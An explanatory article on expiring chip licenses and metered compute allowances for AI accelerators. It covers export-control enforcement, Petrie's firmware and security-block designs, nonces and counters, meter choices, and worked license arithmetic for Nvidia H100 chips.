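# Expiring licenses and metered compute allowances for AI chips

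## What an expiring chip license is

An expiring chip license is a signed digital message that lets one particular chip run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. When the chip reaches the limit, it stops or slows down until its owner supplies another license. A regulator, the manufacturer, or several states acting together may serve as the issuer, which signs the licenses. The issuer can restrict the chip's use by withholding the next license.

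The proposals concern AI accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) made for data centers. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give the usual reasons for governing AI through these chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects, and a few companies dominate their supply (Nvidia in design, TSMC in fabrication). A leading developer typically trains its systems on more than 100,000 accelerators. High-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would affect little else.

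### The problem after the sale

Export controls are government rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a permit for them, called an export license. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce imposed broad controls on AI chips bound for China. A year later it extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries suspected of passing chips on to China.

These controls take effect when a chip is sold. Once it has left the country, neither exporters nor Commerce officials have a reliable way of knowing who holds it or how the holder uses it, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In one case the paper recounts, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then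 shipped them to China. Setting up a shell company online takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, while exposing one and adding it to the US blacklist can take investigators years.

In September 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) split the problem of checking on exported chips into three parts: where a chip ends up, who has it, and what they do with it. Even knowing all three would not stop the chip from running. Once someone has smuggled chips, export controls "do nothing to lower the chips' misuse potential," according to the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. A chip license would give the issuer some control over the chip after the sale.

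### License, meter and throttling action

In a January 2024 paper, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, divided the mechanism into three components, as O'Gara and colleagues report.

The license states how much use it grants, called the allowance. It can also include an identifier for the chip and a serial number for the license. The sample license in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) grants one chip 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that times the chip's operations.

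The meter is a counter on the chip that subtracts use from the allowance. According to RAND, it might count things such as hours, energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory. Modern GPUs already track many of these.

The throttling action is what happens to the chip when its license has run out and no new one has arrived. It can shut off everything or restrict a single function, such as memory transfers, by stopping it or only slowing it down.

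The mechanism needs all three. Without a meter or a clock the license would never run out, and without a throttling action the meter would only produce a record of use. (Such a record has its uses: a separate family of proposals would have chips sign their own usage measurements for a regulator to read.)

Commercial versions exist. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licenses before certain functions of their Intel chips will work, and CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) compares its own version of the idea to the product keys that unlock proprietary software. But commercial chip security does not usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, and a smuggler with thousands of disabled chips would have a strong reason to attempt such an attack. CNAS says that existing technology needs hardening before anyone relies on it to enforce export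 controls.

### The security tools underneath

Chip licensing borrows nearly all its parts from ordinary computer security. The most basic is the digital signature, which uses a pair of mathematically related keys. The issuer signs a message with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message since. The chip needs only the public key. This is an advantage when the suspected attacker owns the chip because, as Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the device holds no secret to extract.

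Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Petrie's 2024 design puts the license check in the firmware, so an owner who could load their own firmware could leave the check out. Secure boot prevents this. At power-on, the chip checks the firmware for the manufacturer's signature and will not start without it. Firmware from before the license check existed would still have a genuine signature, so the design also needs rollback protection, a counter that only increases and sets the oldest version the chip will accept. Nvidia's product brief for its H100 accelerator, which Petrie quotes, lists both features. He therefore thought a firmware update could bring a first version of the design to chips already sold.

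A nonce is a number used once. The chip generates it at random, the owner passes it to the issuer, and the issuer signs a license valid only for that number. Without a nonce or some other safeguard against reuse, an owner could save one valid license and reuse it forever. For nonces of 128 bits, Petrie puts the chance that a new one matches the nonce in any earlier license at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>, even after 36 trillion licenses.

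Attestation sends information in the opposite direction, from the chip to the issuer. The chip collects facts about itself, such as its identity and firmware version, and signs them with a private key stored inside it. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys, so a remote party can check the signed statement. An issuer could require such a statement before renewing a license, to confirm that the chip still runs firmware that includes the license check. Unlike the license check, attestation depends on a secret in the chip. An owner who extracted the private key could use it to sign false statements on another device.

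### Why silence has to stop the chip

Petrie concludes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" command to a smuggled chip. The holder controls every path by which the command could arrive, and can unplug the network, put the machine in a shielded room and keep the room's location secret. A more obvious design than an expiring license, in which every chip runs until the regulator turns it off, would therefore fail whenever the holder blocked the command.

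A chip with an expiring license stops working unless it has recently received authorization, much as a train with a dead man's switch stops unless the driver keeps a pedal pressed. Disconnecting the chip from the outside world blocks renewals, so the license lapses. The issuer can therefore shut the chip down without finding or contacting it, simply by no longer signing new authorizations.

This solves the problem of delivery but not the problem of detection. An issuer that does not know a chip has been resold will keep renewing its license. A smuggler would have to file false applications for as long as the chips were in use, which Petrie counts as an added obstacle, and a random inspection that found chips missing would give the regulator grounds to cut them off. But the Malaysian shell company, which had its chips on display for inspectors, would presumably have got its first licenses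 without trouble.

The idea is usually called "offline licensing" because the chip can check a license without contacting a network. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, describes a signed authorization with a budget and an expiry that the chip can verify this way. Petrie suggests that an owner could request licenses for chips with no network connection by collecting the chips' identifiers and sending them to the regulator by email or through a web portal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mentions delivering licenses on physical media. A data center can therefore keep its chips disconnected for security and still license them, as long as someone carries the license files in.

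Expiry also makes refusal slow. The issuer cannot recall a license that a chip has already accepted, so a refusal takes effect only when the current allowance and any licenses the owner has in reserve run out. CNAS's December 2024 paper relies on this delay when it says that offline licensing does not imply an ability to shut chips down remotely at will, an ability it does not advocate. *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* (Castro, 2024) objects that foreign buyers would fear a unilateral shutdown of their computing clusters by the US government. CNAS is right about the timing, but Castro is more persuasive about the issuer's power. An issuer can still shut down a cluster by withholding new licenses and waiting, and a buyer deciding whose chips to purchase will care more about that than about the delay.

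### How a chip license differs from its neighbors

In a hypothetical case from Castro's article, Nvidia sells 10,000 GPUs to a technology company in India, which later resells them to a Chinese firm.

An export license is a legal permit for a shipment, and the chip never reads it. O'Gara and colleagues note that export licenses and chip licenses are unrelated, although a government could tie them together. CNAS suggested in January 2024 that early chip licenses on exported hardware could follow the terms of the export license.

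Secure boot and attestation at start-up verify that a chip is genuine and runs genuine firmware, so the same chip would pass in China or in India. Passing the check also does not expire after a set number of hours of work.

In location verification, servers at known places send the chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals travel at a finite speed, so the delay sets a maximum distance between chip and server. This could show that the 10,000 GPUs had left India, or at least that their owner could no longer prove they were there, but it would not stop the GPUs from working. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the technique, stresses that the software could not alter a chip's performance or disable it. Location reporting is most of what lawmakers and chipmakers have accepted so far.

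Limits on connection restrict the size of a cluster. RAND's version, the "fixed set", lets a chip communicate at high speed only with a group of chips authorized in advance. The Chinese firm could use the chips it bought in small groups but would struggle to join the groups into one machine for training a large model. Unlike an expiring license, such a limit can stay in place for the life of the chip without renewal.

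With chip licenses, GPUs in China would work until their allowance ran out, and Nvidia or the US government could then decline to sign another license. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement proposals for international AI agreements, therefore classifies licensing as "authorization", separate from methods that observe what chips do and hardware controls that cap what they can do.

Licensing and location tracking work together in practice, because an issuer needs grounds for refusing to renew a license. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for location tracking that is always on, since an owner who can disable it can use the chip in an unauthorized place undetected. With licensing, the issuer can penalize this by refusing to renew the license of any chip that doesn't report its location. One purpose CNAS gave for its licenses from the start was to penalize users who refuse to take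 part in a verification process required by law.

### Two reports and two purposes

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, asked the public for hardware features that could limit the training of large AI models with dangerous capabilities. Chips with these features might then be exempt from the controls. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published at CNAS by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers on January 8, 2024, proposed "operating licenses" that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The RAND paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* followed on January 18 and introduced the name "offline licensing". Its subtitle refers to technical solutions "to exempt items" from two categories of the control list, which is close to a direct reply to the bureau's request.

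The first purpose was thus to enforce export controls. CNAS added a second for later, which was to enforce international agreements or other rules on the large-scale training and use of AI. In a *WIRED* article that CNAS excerpted, Fist compared the underlying technology to the seismometers that detect underground nuclear tests and so make test treaties possible. The comparison suits attestation and usage reports better than licensing, because a seismometer can only detect a forbidden test, whereas a license that isn't renewed stops the work itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* presents this ability to stop work as the appeal of offline licensing, which it calls a controllable "pause button" for AI development on hardware already in use.

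The license file could look the same whether it enforces export controls or an agreement to hold back AI development. For export controls, the issuer refuses licenses to particular chips that have been diverted, and the exporting country or the manufacturer can sign licenses alone. An agreement to hold back AI development might require refusing licenses to everyone's chips at once, including those of the states that wrote the agreement, and rivals are unlikely to accept that if one of them has the only signing key. For multilateral governance, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that researchers design systems in which several parties provide the licenses together. One such system would be a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to produce a valid license. Petrie proposes a quorum for a different reason, to protect against theft of the keys.

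## How a chip checks and uses up a license

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, looked for the simplest license check that existing AI chips could run. He put it in the firmware, where a single check controls the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design builds thousands of small checks into the chip's circuitry, and each one needs its own license. It should be much harder to defeat, but it is also more of a burden on honest owners, mainly because it uses a different method to stop people from reusing a license.

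### The firmware design

A license in the 2024 design is a small file containing an identifier for one chip, a license number, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. Clock cycles track running time closely, and every AI chip can count them. The issuer signs the file with its private key. The owner loads the file into memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, and the chip then goes through four steps.

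1. At start-up, after secure boot has confirmed that the firmware is genuine, the chip searches its memory for a valid license that it has not used before.
2. If it finds none, it sends an error message requesting a license and does no computing until one arrives.
3. If it finds one, it records the license number as used and adds the license's clock cycles to the meter. The owner can then use the chip normally.
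4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and returns to the search in step 1.

Ideally the memory holds several licenses, so that the chip can move from one to the next without a noticeable break.

The issuer's signature prevents forgery and keeps owners from raising the number of clock cycles in a license. The firmware contains the issuer's public key, and the manufacturer's signature on the firmware protects that key, because secure boot would reject a copy with a different key.

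The chip identifier prevents an owner from running thousands of chips on one license. It must be unique and very hard to change, but the owner must be able to read it to request the right license. If a chip has no such identifier, Petrie suggests that it generate a random one and store it in protected memory.

The license number prevents reuse. The chip accepts a license only if the license's number is larger than any the chip has already used. O'Gara and colleagues summarize the design as rejecting any number *lower* than the last one used, but a chip that followed this wording literally would accept the same license again, since the numbers would be equal. Requiring a larger number also forces owners to use their licenses in order, because a chip that has used number 7 will never accept number 5.

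A license does little if the meter miscounts or the chip keeps running after the allowance reaches zero. The chip therefore needs to check the meter against the allowance often, as part of an operation that no workload can avoid. It also needs a second measurement to check the first. AI chips probably have several internal clocks that could provide one, and Petrie adds that a disagreement between readings must have a consequence, such as the loss of the remaining allowance. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is skeptical of relying on the usage counters in today's chips. These counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces, which makes them the weakest metering option against a determined owner.

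Petrie roughly estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept for a license check in three months and a sturdier version in six. He thought the check would probably be simpler to build than the cryptocurrency mining restrictions Nvidia introduced in 2021, because it doesn't have to tell one kind of workload from another. Those restrictions are a useful precedent for a chipmaker limiting what its own products can do, but they are a poor guide to how well a license check would resist smugglers.

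### Thousands of locks on one chip

The firmware design has one check, one meter and one way of halting, so a single successful attack on any of them lets the whole chip run without a license. Petrie's 2025 design instead spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block has its own meter, which starts at zero when the chip powers on.

Each block generates a nonce. The chip collects the nonces and passes them to the owner, who sends them to the issuer. The issuer signs a separate license for each nonce, and the chip delivers each license to the block that generated its nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer hardwired into the circuit. If the license is valid, the block adds the allowance to its meter, then subtracts one for each operation it carries out. The parts of the chip that carry these messages need little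 protection, because a block rejects any license altered on the way.

Each block also does a small part of the chip's ordinary work, such as addition. Another of Petrie's examples is a switch that sends data left if the first bit of an address is 0 and right if it is 1. When the block's allowance runs out, the switch stops working. The rest of the chip may still have power and run the calculation, but the results will be wrong.

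An attacker would have to get past nearly all of the security blocks without damaging the work they do, whereas a single successful attack is usually enough to defeat a computer system's defenses. This holds only if the chip has no useful route around the blocks, so Petrie calls for an audit of the physical layout to confirm that every path for data and computation passes through several of them. He would also place the security transistors right next to the working ones, so that altering the security transistors risks breaking the working ones.

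Putting many copies of the block on a chip does not protect against a design mistake, which every copy would share, or against theft of the issuer's signing key, which would let the thief sign licenses that every copy would accept. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several kinds of block on one chip, with different signature methods, including some that should withstand quantum computers.

One of Petrie's variants uses no cryptography. The manufacturer writes 10,000 secret bits into the block and gives the issuer a copy. Each nonce selects 50 of the bits, and a valid license must contain them. Every license reveals part of the secret, so these blocks would renew their licenses about monthly. Petrie estimates that past licenses would have revealed half of the bits after five years, but that guessing a license would still take about a year if the block allowed one attempt per second. The drawback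 is that these blocks hold secrets, which the main design avoids.

### Checking the arithmetic

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a security block. Engineers have built one with just under 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. One published design for the random number generator uses only 70 transistors. Petrie rounds up to 40,000 transistors for the whole block. At that size, 10,000 blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

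Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once designers add constant-time cryptography, random masking and detectors for electrical interference. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have learned that resisting attacks takes circuit area, power and design effort. The objection is only partly convincing, because constant-time cryptography and masking keep a chip from leaking its secret keys through its timing or power consumption, and the main type of block has no secret key. That block would still need the detectors, and the variants that store secrets would need all three protections. Even if every block were five times its planned size, 10,000 of them would take up only 2.5 percent of an H100's transistors.

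Reliability may matter more than size. If one block in a million had a fault that made it stop, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a stopped block through no fault of their owners. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could prevent legitimate use, but expects the methods chip designers already use for other components to keep the risk low.

The issuer also has to sign more licenses. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day, which comes to 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 per second. The firmware design would need 2 million a day for the same chips on the same schedule. O'Gara and colleagues, writing about the simpler firmware design, list handling licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips among the questions that still need research.

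The paper uses the same assumptions to calculate the chance that a nonce repeats, and here it contains a slip. Over five years, 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licenses a day, would use 3.65 trillion licenses. The paper gives 36 trillion. (With 10,000 blocks per chip, the number in the size estimate, the answer would be 36.5 trillion, so the two figures may come from different drafts.)

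The conclusion still holds with the corrected total. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, so the chance that a new nonce matches one in an earlier license is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup> with the paper's total and 1 in 10<sup>26</sup> with the corrected one. Even the chance that any two of the 3.65 trillion nonces match each other is only about 1 in 50 trillion. These estimates hold only if the nonces are random, so the design needs a random number generator that nobody can bias. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block.

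### A stored counter or a fresh nonce

The firmware design tracks used licenses with a number that must be stored in memory the owner cannot change. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because outside equipment can write to it. Signing the record would not help, because the owner could restore an older copy that also has a genuine signature. Petrie prefers a counter that can only go up, like the one that blocks old firmware. The counter could use eFuses, which are tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore.

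A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare eFuse bits, and Nvidia's public documents do not give the number for an H100. If each license uses up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits can accept 100 licenses in its lifetime, or about one every 18 days over five years.

If the chip generates a fresh nonce for each license, it doesn't need this record. It only has to hold the current nonce until the matching license arrives, which it can do in ordinary working memory. Petrie included this method in the 2024 paper as a fallback for chips without enough protected memory. The drawback is that each license requires an exchange of messages, because the issuer cannot sign it until the chip has generated the nonce.

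With a stored counter, the issuer can sign licenses 8 to 20 today and the owner can keep them until the chip needs them. These licenses would keep a data center running through an outage at the issuer, but also after the issuer had decided to cut it off. Petrie suggests that before sending more licenses, the issuer ask for attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. With nonces, the owner cannot stockpile licenses, although the issuer could still put a large allowance into a single one.

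The 2025 paper also describes a security block that combines the two methods. The block forms its nonce from a permanent block number and a count of the licenses used so far. The nonce is unique without being random, and the issuer can work out the next one, so it could sign licenses ahead of time. But the block again needs lasting memory. Petrie allows 2,000 one-time-writable bits per block for daily licenses over five years, or 20 million bits on a chip with 10,000 blocks. Writing each bit takes a high voltage from outside the block, and someone who interfered with that voltage could keep the count from advancing. A safe design would therefore have to confirm that the bit had changed before accepting the license.

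### Power cuts and disconnected sites

Both designs lose the unused part of the allowance when the chip loses power. To save it, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite constantly and that nobody else can write to, which is harder to provide than a counter that only goes up.

In the firmware design, a restart mostly just wastes the time left on the current license. Petrie's sample license of 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles would last just under six days on a chip running at 2 billion cycles per second. An owner who restarts the chip after one day loses nearly five days, but the chip can start again at once if it has another license in memory. Each restart also uses up a license number, so a chip with room for only 100 licenses would permanently run out after 100 restarts. Restarts also make it harder to judge how many licenses an owner needs. If the issuer provides spares to cover them,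 an owner whose chips rarely restart will build up a stockpile.

In the main 2025 design, a restart sets every block's allowance to zero and gives the block a new nonce, which no existing license matches. After a power failure, a data center would have to collect nonces from all of its chips, send them to the issuer and wait for new licenses before it could do any work. Petrie recommends allowances that last several days in case the network connection fails, but a power failure would still erase them.

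The firmware design works fairly well for air-gapped data centers, which have no outside network connection. Once the issuer has the list of chip identifiers, only license files need to enter the site. If the issuer also wants attestation about used licenses, however, those reports have to leave the site.

The 2025 design requires each chip to send out data at every renewal. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that operators of air-gapped sites may worry about leaks. That figure fits a chip with somewhat under 1,000 blocks; 10,000 blocks with 128-bit nonces would produce 160 kilobytes. At 10 kilobytes per chip, a data center with 100,000 chips would send out a gigabyte each time. Because encrypted secrets look just like random numbers, an inspector could not tell from the file whether it contained only nonces.

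If people carry the files by hand, the firmware design might let them bring in a few months of licenses in one trip. With the main 2025 design, they would have to carry nonces out and licenses back for every renewal and after every power failure.

### Which attackers each design can handle

CNAS sorted the settings for chip security into three grades, which O'Gara and colleagues later adopted. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and don't care whether they are discovered.

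The firmware design fits the minimally adversarial setting best. It would stop a company that might bend the rules but would not physically attack its own hardware. Petrie acknowledges that, without hardware changes, the design is vulnerable to physical attack. He is counting on such attacks needing expensive equipment and working too unreliably to use on thousands of chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes firmware protected by secure boot as harder to get around than software but not completely resistant to physical attacks.

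Unannounced inspections and tamper-evident packaging could extend the firmware design to some covertly adversarial settings, where a data center would lose a great deal if an inspector found altered chips. They would do much less against smugglers, whom the design is meant to stop. Inspectors don't know where smuggled chips are, so evidence of tampering may never reach anyone who could act on it. Once the chips have disappeared, a smuggler, though acting covertly, can tamper with them much as an openly adversarial government would.

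Petrie and Aarne similarly distinguish between covert and overt opponents for a different design, in which a sealed enclosure surrounds the accelerator. They consider evidence of tampering enough to discourage covert opponents, but they want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently before an overt opponent can get around the controls.

Petrie's 2025 design is meant to resist a well-funded covert opponent, such as a secret billion-dollar project run by a non-state group with hardware expertise. His more ambitious goal is to resist a government that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession. In both cases, the aim is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. An attacker who spent months unlocking a handful of chips would not have defeated the design, because so few chips are of little use for training a leading AI model.

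Ansari agrees that scale is the main protection against governments. A state laboratory could alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be implausibly expensive. Ansari is more worried about sabotage during design or manufacture, which could put the same hidden weakness into an entire production run. Having ten thousand blocks would not help if all of them were compromised at the factory. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips to check that they match it. A rival state would presumably want its own experts to do the checking.

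### What anyone has built

Neither design has been built. Petrie called the firmware version a "somewhat opinionated best guess" and asked for outside auditors and a bug bounty to test it. O'Gara and colleagues also described its defenses against forgery, reuse and sharing, but Petrie co-wrote their paper, so it is not an independent check. The paper called research on licensing hardware for AI "nascent".

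Ansari's paper, from April 2026, reviews 20 proposed mechanisms for governing AI through hardware. It rates embedded off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype, and gives the same rating to on-chip metering and hardware-enforced licenses. Because the paper relies on published work, it assesses the reasoning behind the 2025 design but does not test a circuit.

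The nearest thing to a prototype is a Princeton undergraduate thesis from the same month, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026). It describes a circuit that disables or slows a GPU when it receives an authenticated 64-byte message. Forzani implemented the circuit for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, in code that engineers use to specify a circuit before manufacture. In his tests, the circuit accepted genuine messages and used a counter to recognize and reject repeated ones. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, and the cryptographic part would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

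These results support the claim that the circuitry can be small and fast. They aren't a test of a chip license, because Forzani's GPU keeps running until it receives a message to stop. The circuit also stores a secret key, which Petrie's main design avoids. Nobody has yet shown thousands of blocks requesting, checking and using up their own licenses on a working accelerator.

Even after a successful prototype, the transition to chips with new security hardware would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading accelerators. Older chips would then remain useful for advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the full transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. The firmware design's main advantage is that it could be installed on chips already in use during that time.

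## What the allowance counts: time, clock cycles, operations or energy

A license can run out on a set date or after a set amount of use. Both of Petrie's designs limit use, and his firmware version counts it in clock cycles. Other proposals would count arithmetic operations, data moved or energy. The choice affects what hardware the chip needs and how much work an owner can get from each license.

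### Expiring on a date or after an amount of use

To enforce an expiry date, a chip has to track the date itself, because its owner controls the host computer and could make it report the same date forever. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest a tamper-resistant real-time clock, which could be a counter that goes up at a steady rate and is constantly corrected for temperature and pressure. An attacker might still try to slow the clock by changing the conditions around the chip or disturbing its power supply. If sensors detected anything unusual, the chip could delete the private keys it uses for licensing or identification.

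The clock also has to keep running when the chip is off, so it needs a battery inside the protective enclosure with enough charge to last through restarts, shipping and storage. A capacitor could store enough energy to trigger the tamper response if someone removes the battery or it runs down. An honest owner whose battery ran down in storage would presumably lose the chip's keys too.

A limit on use requires only a counter that the owner cannot reset, not a clock, but unused licenses then don't expire with time. In Petrie's firmware design, any unused licenses in the chip's memory would still work two years later. O'Gara and colleagues give this as a reason to add a clock, since owners could otherwise save up licenses and use them all at once. A license could limit both use and time, and expire when it reached either limit.

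The counter is harder to build if it has to keep a fast-changing number through a power cut. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so a chip cannot update it after every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the count in fast memory and copying it to flash about once an hour, with a capacitor to power one last copy if the electricity fails. Without the capacitor, an owner could cut the power just before each copy and erase nearly an hour of use from the count. Another option is to round the count up each time the chip starts, so that any unrecorded use still counts against the owner's allowance.

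### What each meter tracks

O'Gara and colleagues adapted a list of possible meters from RAND. The main ones fail to measure different things, and each needs a different kind of check.

| Meter | What it tracks | What it misses | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | The matrix multiplication that makes up most AI work | The purpose of the work; any arithmetic unit without a counter | Energy use |
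| Memory traffic | Movement of model weights, intermediate results and training data | Work on data that stays in the chip's cache | Operation count |
| Interconnect traffic | Work divided among several chips | Work that one chip does alone | The counter at the other end of the link |
| Energy | How hard the chip is working | Differences in efficiency; the purpose of the work | The building's electricity meter |
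| Clock cycles | How long the chip has been running | Idling; number format; differences between chip models | A second clock |

An advantage of counting arithmetic operations is that AI rules already use this measure. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Ansari notes that another order revoked it in January 2025.

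A regulator would still have to define an operation, because AI chips usually multiply and add in a single step that could count as one operation or two. The meter would also have to cover every kind of arithmetic unit, including the floating-point and integer units that RAND lists separately, because an owner could otherwise move work to an unmetered one. Users can reset the operation counters in today's chips, so O'Gara and colleagues want a secure meter that resets only under permitted circumstances, such as a license renewal.

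Memory traffic is a less direct measure of work. According to Nvidia's datasheet, an H100 can move 3.35 terabytes per second to and from its memory. When the chip is also doing 16-bit arithmetic at full speed, it performs about 300 operations per byte moved, but actual jobs vary widely around that ratio. Generating text for one user typically means rereading the model's weights for every word while doing little arithmetic with them, so a memory allowance would restrict this work more than it would restrict training. Owners could also get more work out of the allowance by making better use of the chip's 50-megabyte cache, which Nvidia describes as holding large portions of models and datasets for repeated access.

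A chip with heavy traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast interconnect between GPUs, is probably working as part of a group, but the volume of traffic alone doesn't identify the other chips. It also doesn't distinguish training from serving (running a finished model for users), because developers divide both kinds of work among chips. O'Gara and colleagues report growing interest in training across several smaller clusters in different places. Training methods that work over slow long-distance links would probably also use less of an interconnect allowance.

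Energy is the easiest of these to measure from outside the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider power readings difficult to falsify without physical changes to the hardware. But an efficient chip does more computation per joule than an older one, and 8-bit arithmetic takes less energy per operation than 16-bit. Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100's 700-watt limit as configurable, and since chips generally do more computation per joule at lower speeds, an owner could turn down the power to get more from an energy allowance. Power use also reveals little about what the computation is for. Ansari points out that power use at the level of a whole facility cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling without other evidence. No published study has measured how often a test that tried to identify AI training from power use would raise a false alarm.

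### The case for clock cycles

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them, a chip's internal clocks could probably be checked against one another, and cycles track running time, which is simple to regulate. His design also doesn't need a finer measure, because it only has to turn chips on or off.

These are good reasons for an on-off switch aimed at smugglers. The issuer wants a diverted chip to stop within a reasonable time and cares little whether the chip has spent that time training a model or waiting for data. O'Gara and colleagues write that Petrie also argues that cycles are an effective proxy for the number of operations used in training. His paper makes only the narrower claim about running time, and the broader claim is much harder to defend.

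A chip that spends half its time waiting for data uses up cycles as fast as one that is always busy. A cycle also counts the same whether the chip is working with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, although an H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per cycle. Nvidia's software and hardware for language models switch between the two formats from one layer of the model to the next.

Newer chips also do more work per clock cycle. According to the figures in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*, an H100 does about 2.4 times as much 16-bit work per cycle as an A100, the previous model. An issuer could correct for this by giving each model a different allowance, since every license names a particular chip.

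A cycle count is approximate even as a measure of time, because chips slow their clocks to save power or avoid overheating. A license lasts twice as long on a chip running at half speed. Some parts of a chip may stop their clocks when idle, so the design has to specify which clock the meter follows.

### What a license for 10<sup>15</sup> cycles allows

Petrie's sample license grants 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. The amount of work this allows depends on the chip's clock speed and how many operations it can do per cycle.

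Nvidia's datasheet lists a peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the data-center version of the H100. The figure has an asterisk, which means "with sparsity" according to the University of Tübingen's *H100*, a page on the chips in its computing cluster. Sparsity is a feature that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in suitable data. For dense arithmetic, which skips nothing, the peak is half as high. Reference notes by Glenn K. Lockwood list the dense peak as 989.4 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 1,978.9 trillion for 8-bit numbers.

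We assume a clock speed of 1.83 billion cycles per second. Wccftech lists a maximum of about 1.85 billion, but the lower number fits the chip's published peak performance better. At 1.83 billion, reaching that peak requires each of the 528 tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, to do almost exactly 1,024 operations per cycle. That figure is plausible because 1,024 is a power of two, which hardware designers favor.

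- **Running time:** 10<sup>15</sup> cycles ÷ 1.83 × 10<sup>9</sup> cycles per second ≈ 546,000 seconds, or 6.3 days.
- **Operations per cycle:** 989.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 1.83 × 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 540,000.
- **Most 16-bit work per license:** 10<sup>15</sup> × 540,000 = 5.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations.
- **Most 8-bit work per license:** about 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would therefore need about 185,000 licenses if every chip did 16-bit arithmetic at its peak rate for the whole run. Real training runs operate well below that rate because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40 percent of the peak rate, the same run would need about 460,000 licenses.

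An issuer that wanted to cap total work by counting cycles would have to choose between these numbers. If it granted 460,000 licenses so that a developer at 40 percent utilization could finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same licenses would permit up to 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 8-bit arithmetic at the peak. Few developers would get close to that, but any who improved their software could do more work without asking for more licenses.

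The example also shows that a weekly license does little to restrict a large data center. At 40 percent of their peak, 100,000 H100s would take about 29 days to perform a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and each chip would use between four and five licenses. An issuer that routinely renewed these licenses would permit about one such run a month.

### Checking one meter against another

Using several meters makes tampering harder because an attacker has to keep all the readings consistent. How much harder depends on which reading the attacker changes.

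If an attacker made an H100's cycle counter run slow, the operation counter might reveal it, since the chip cannot do more than about 540,000 dense 16-bit operations per cycle. But if the chip were working at 40 percent of its peak, the attacker could hide more than half of its cycles without the chip appearing to exceed that limit. Comparing the cycle counter with a second clock would reveal much smaller slowdowns, because their rates should stay in a predictable ratio whatever the chip is doing.

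If the attacker slows the operation counter instead, the cycle count would not help, because a busy chip with a slow operation counter looks just like an idle one. Energy use is a better check, since a chip drawing close to 700 watts while reporting almost no arithmetic would look suspicious. Some honest jobs also use a lot of power to move data around, though, so the chip would need a threshold. If a failed check wipes out the remaining allowance, as Petrie proposes, too strict a threshold would make honest owners lose allowance they had not used.
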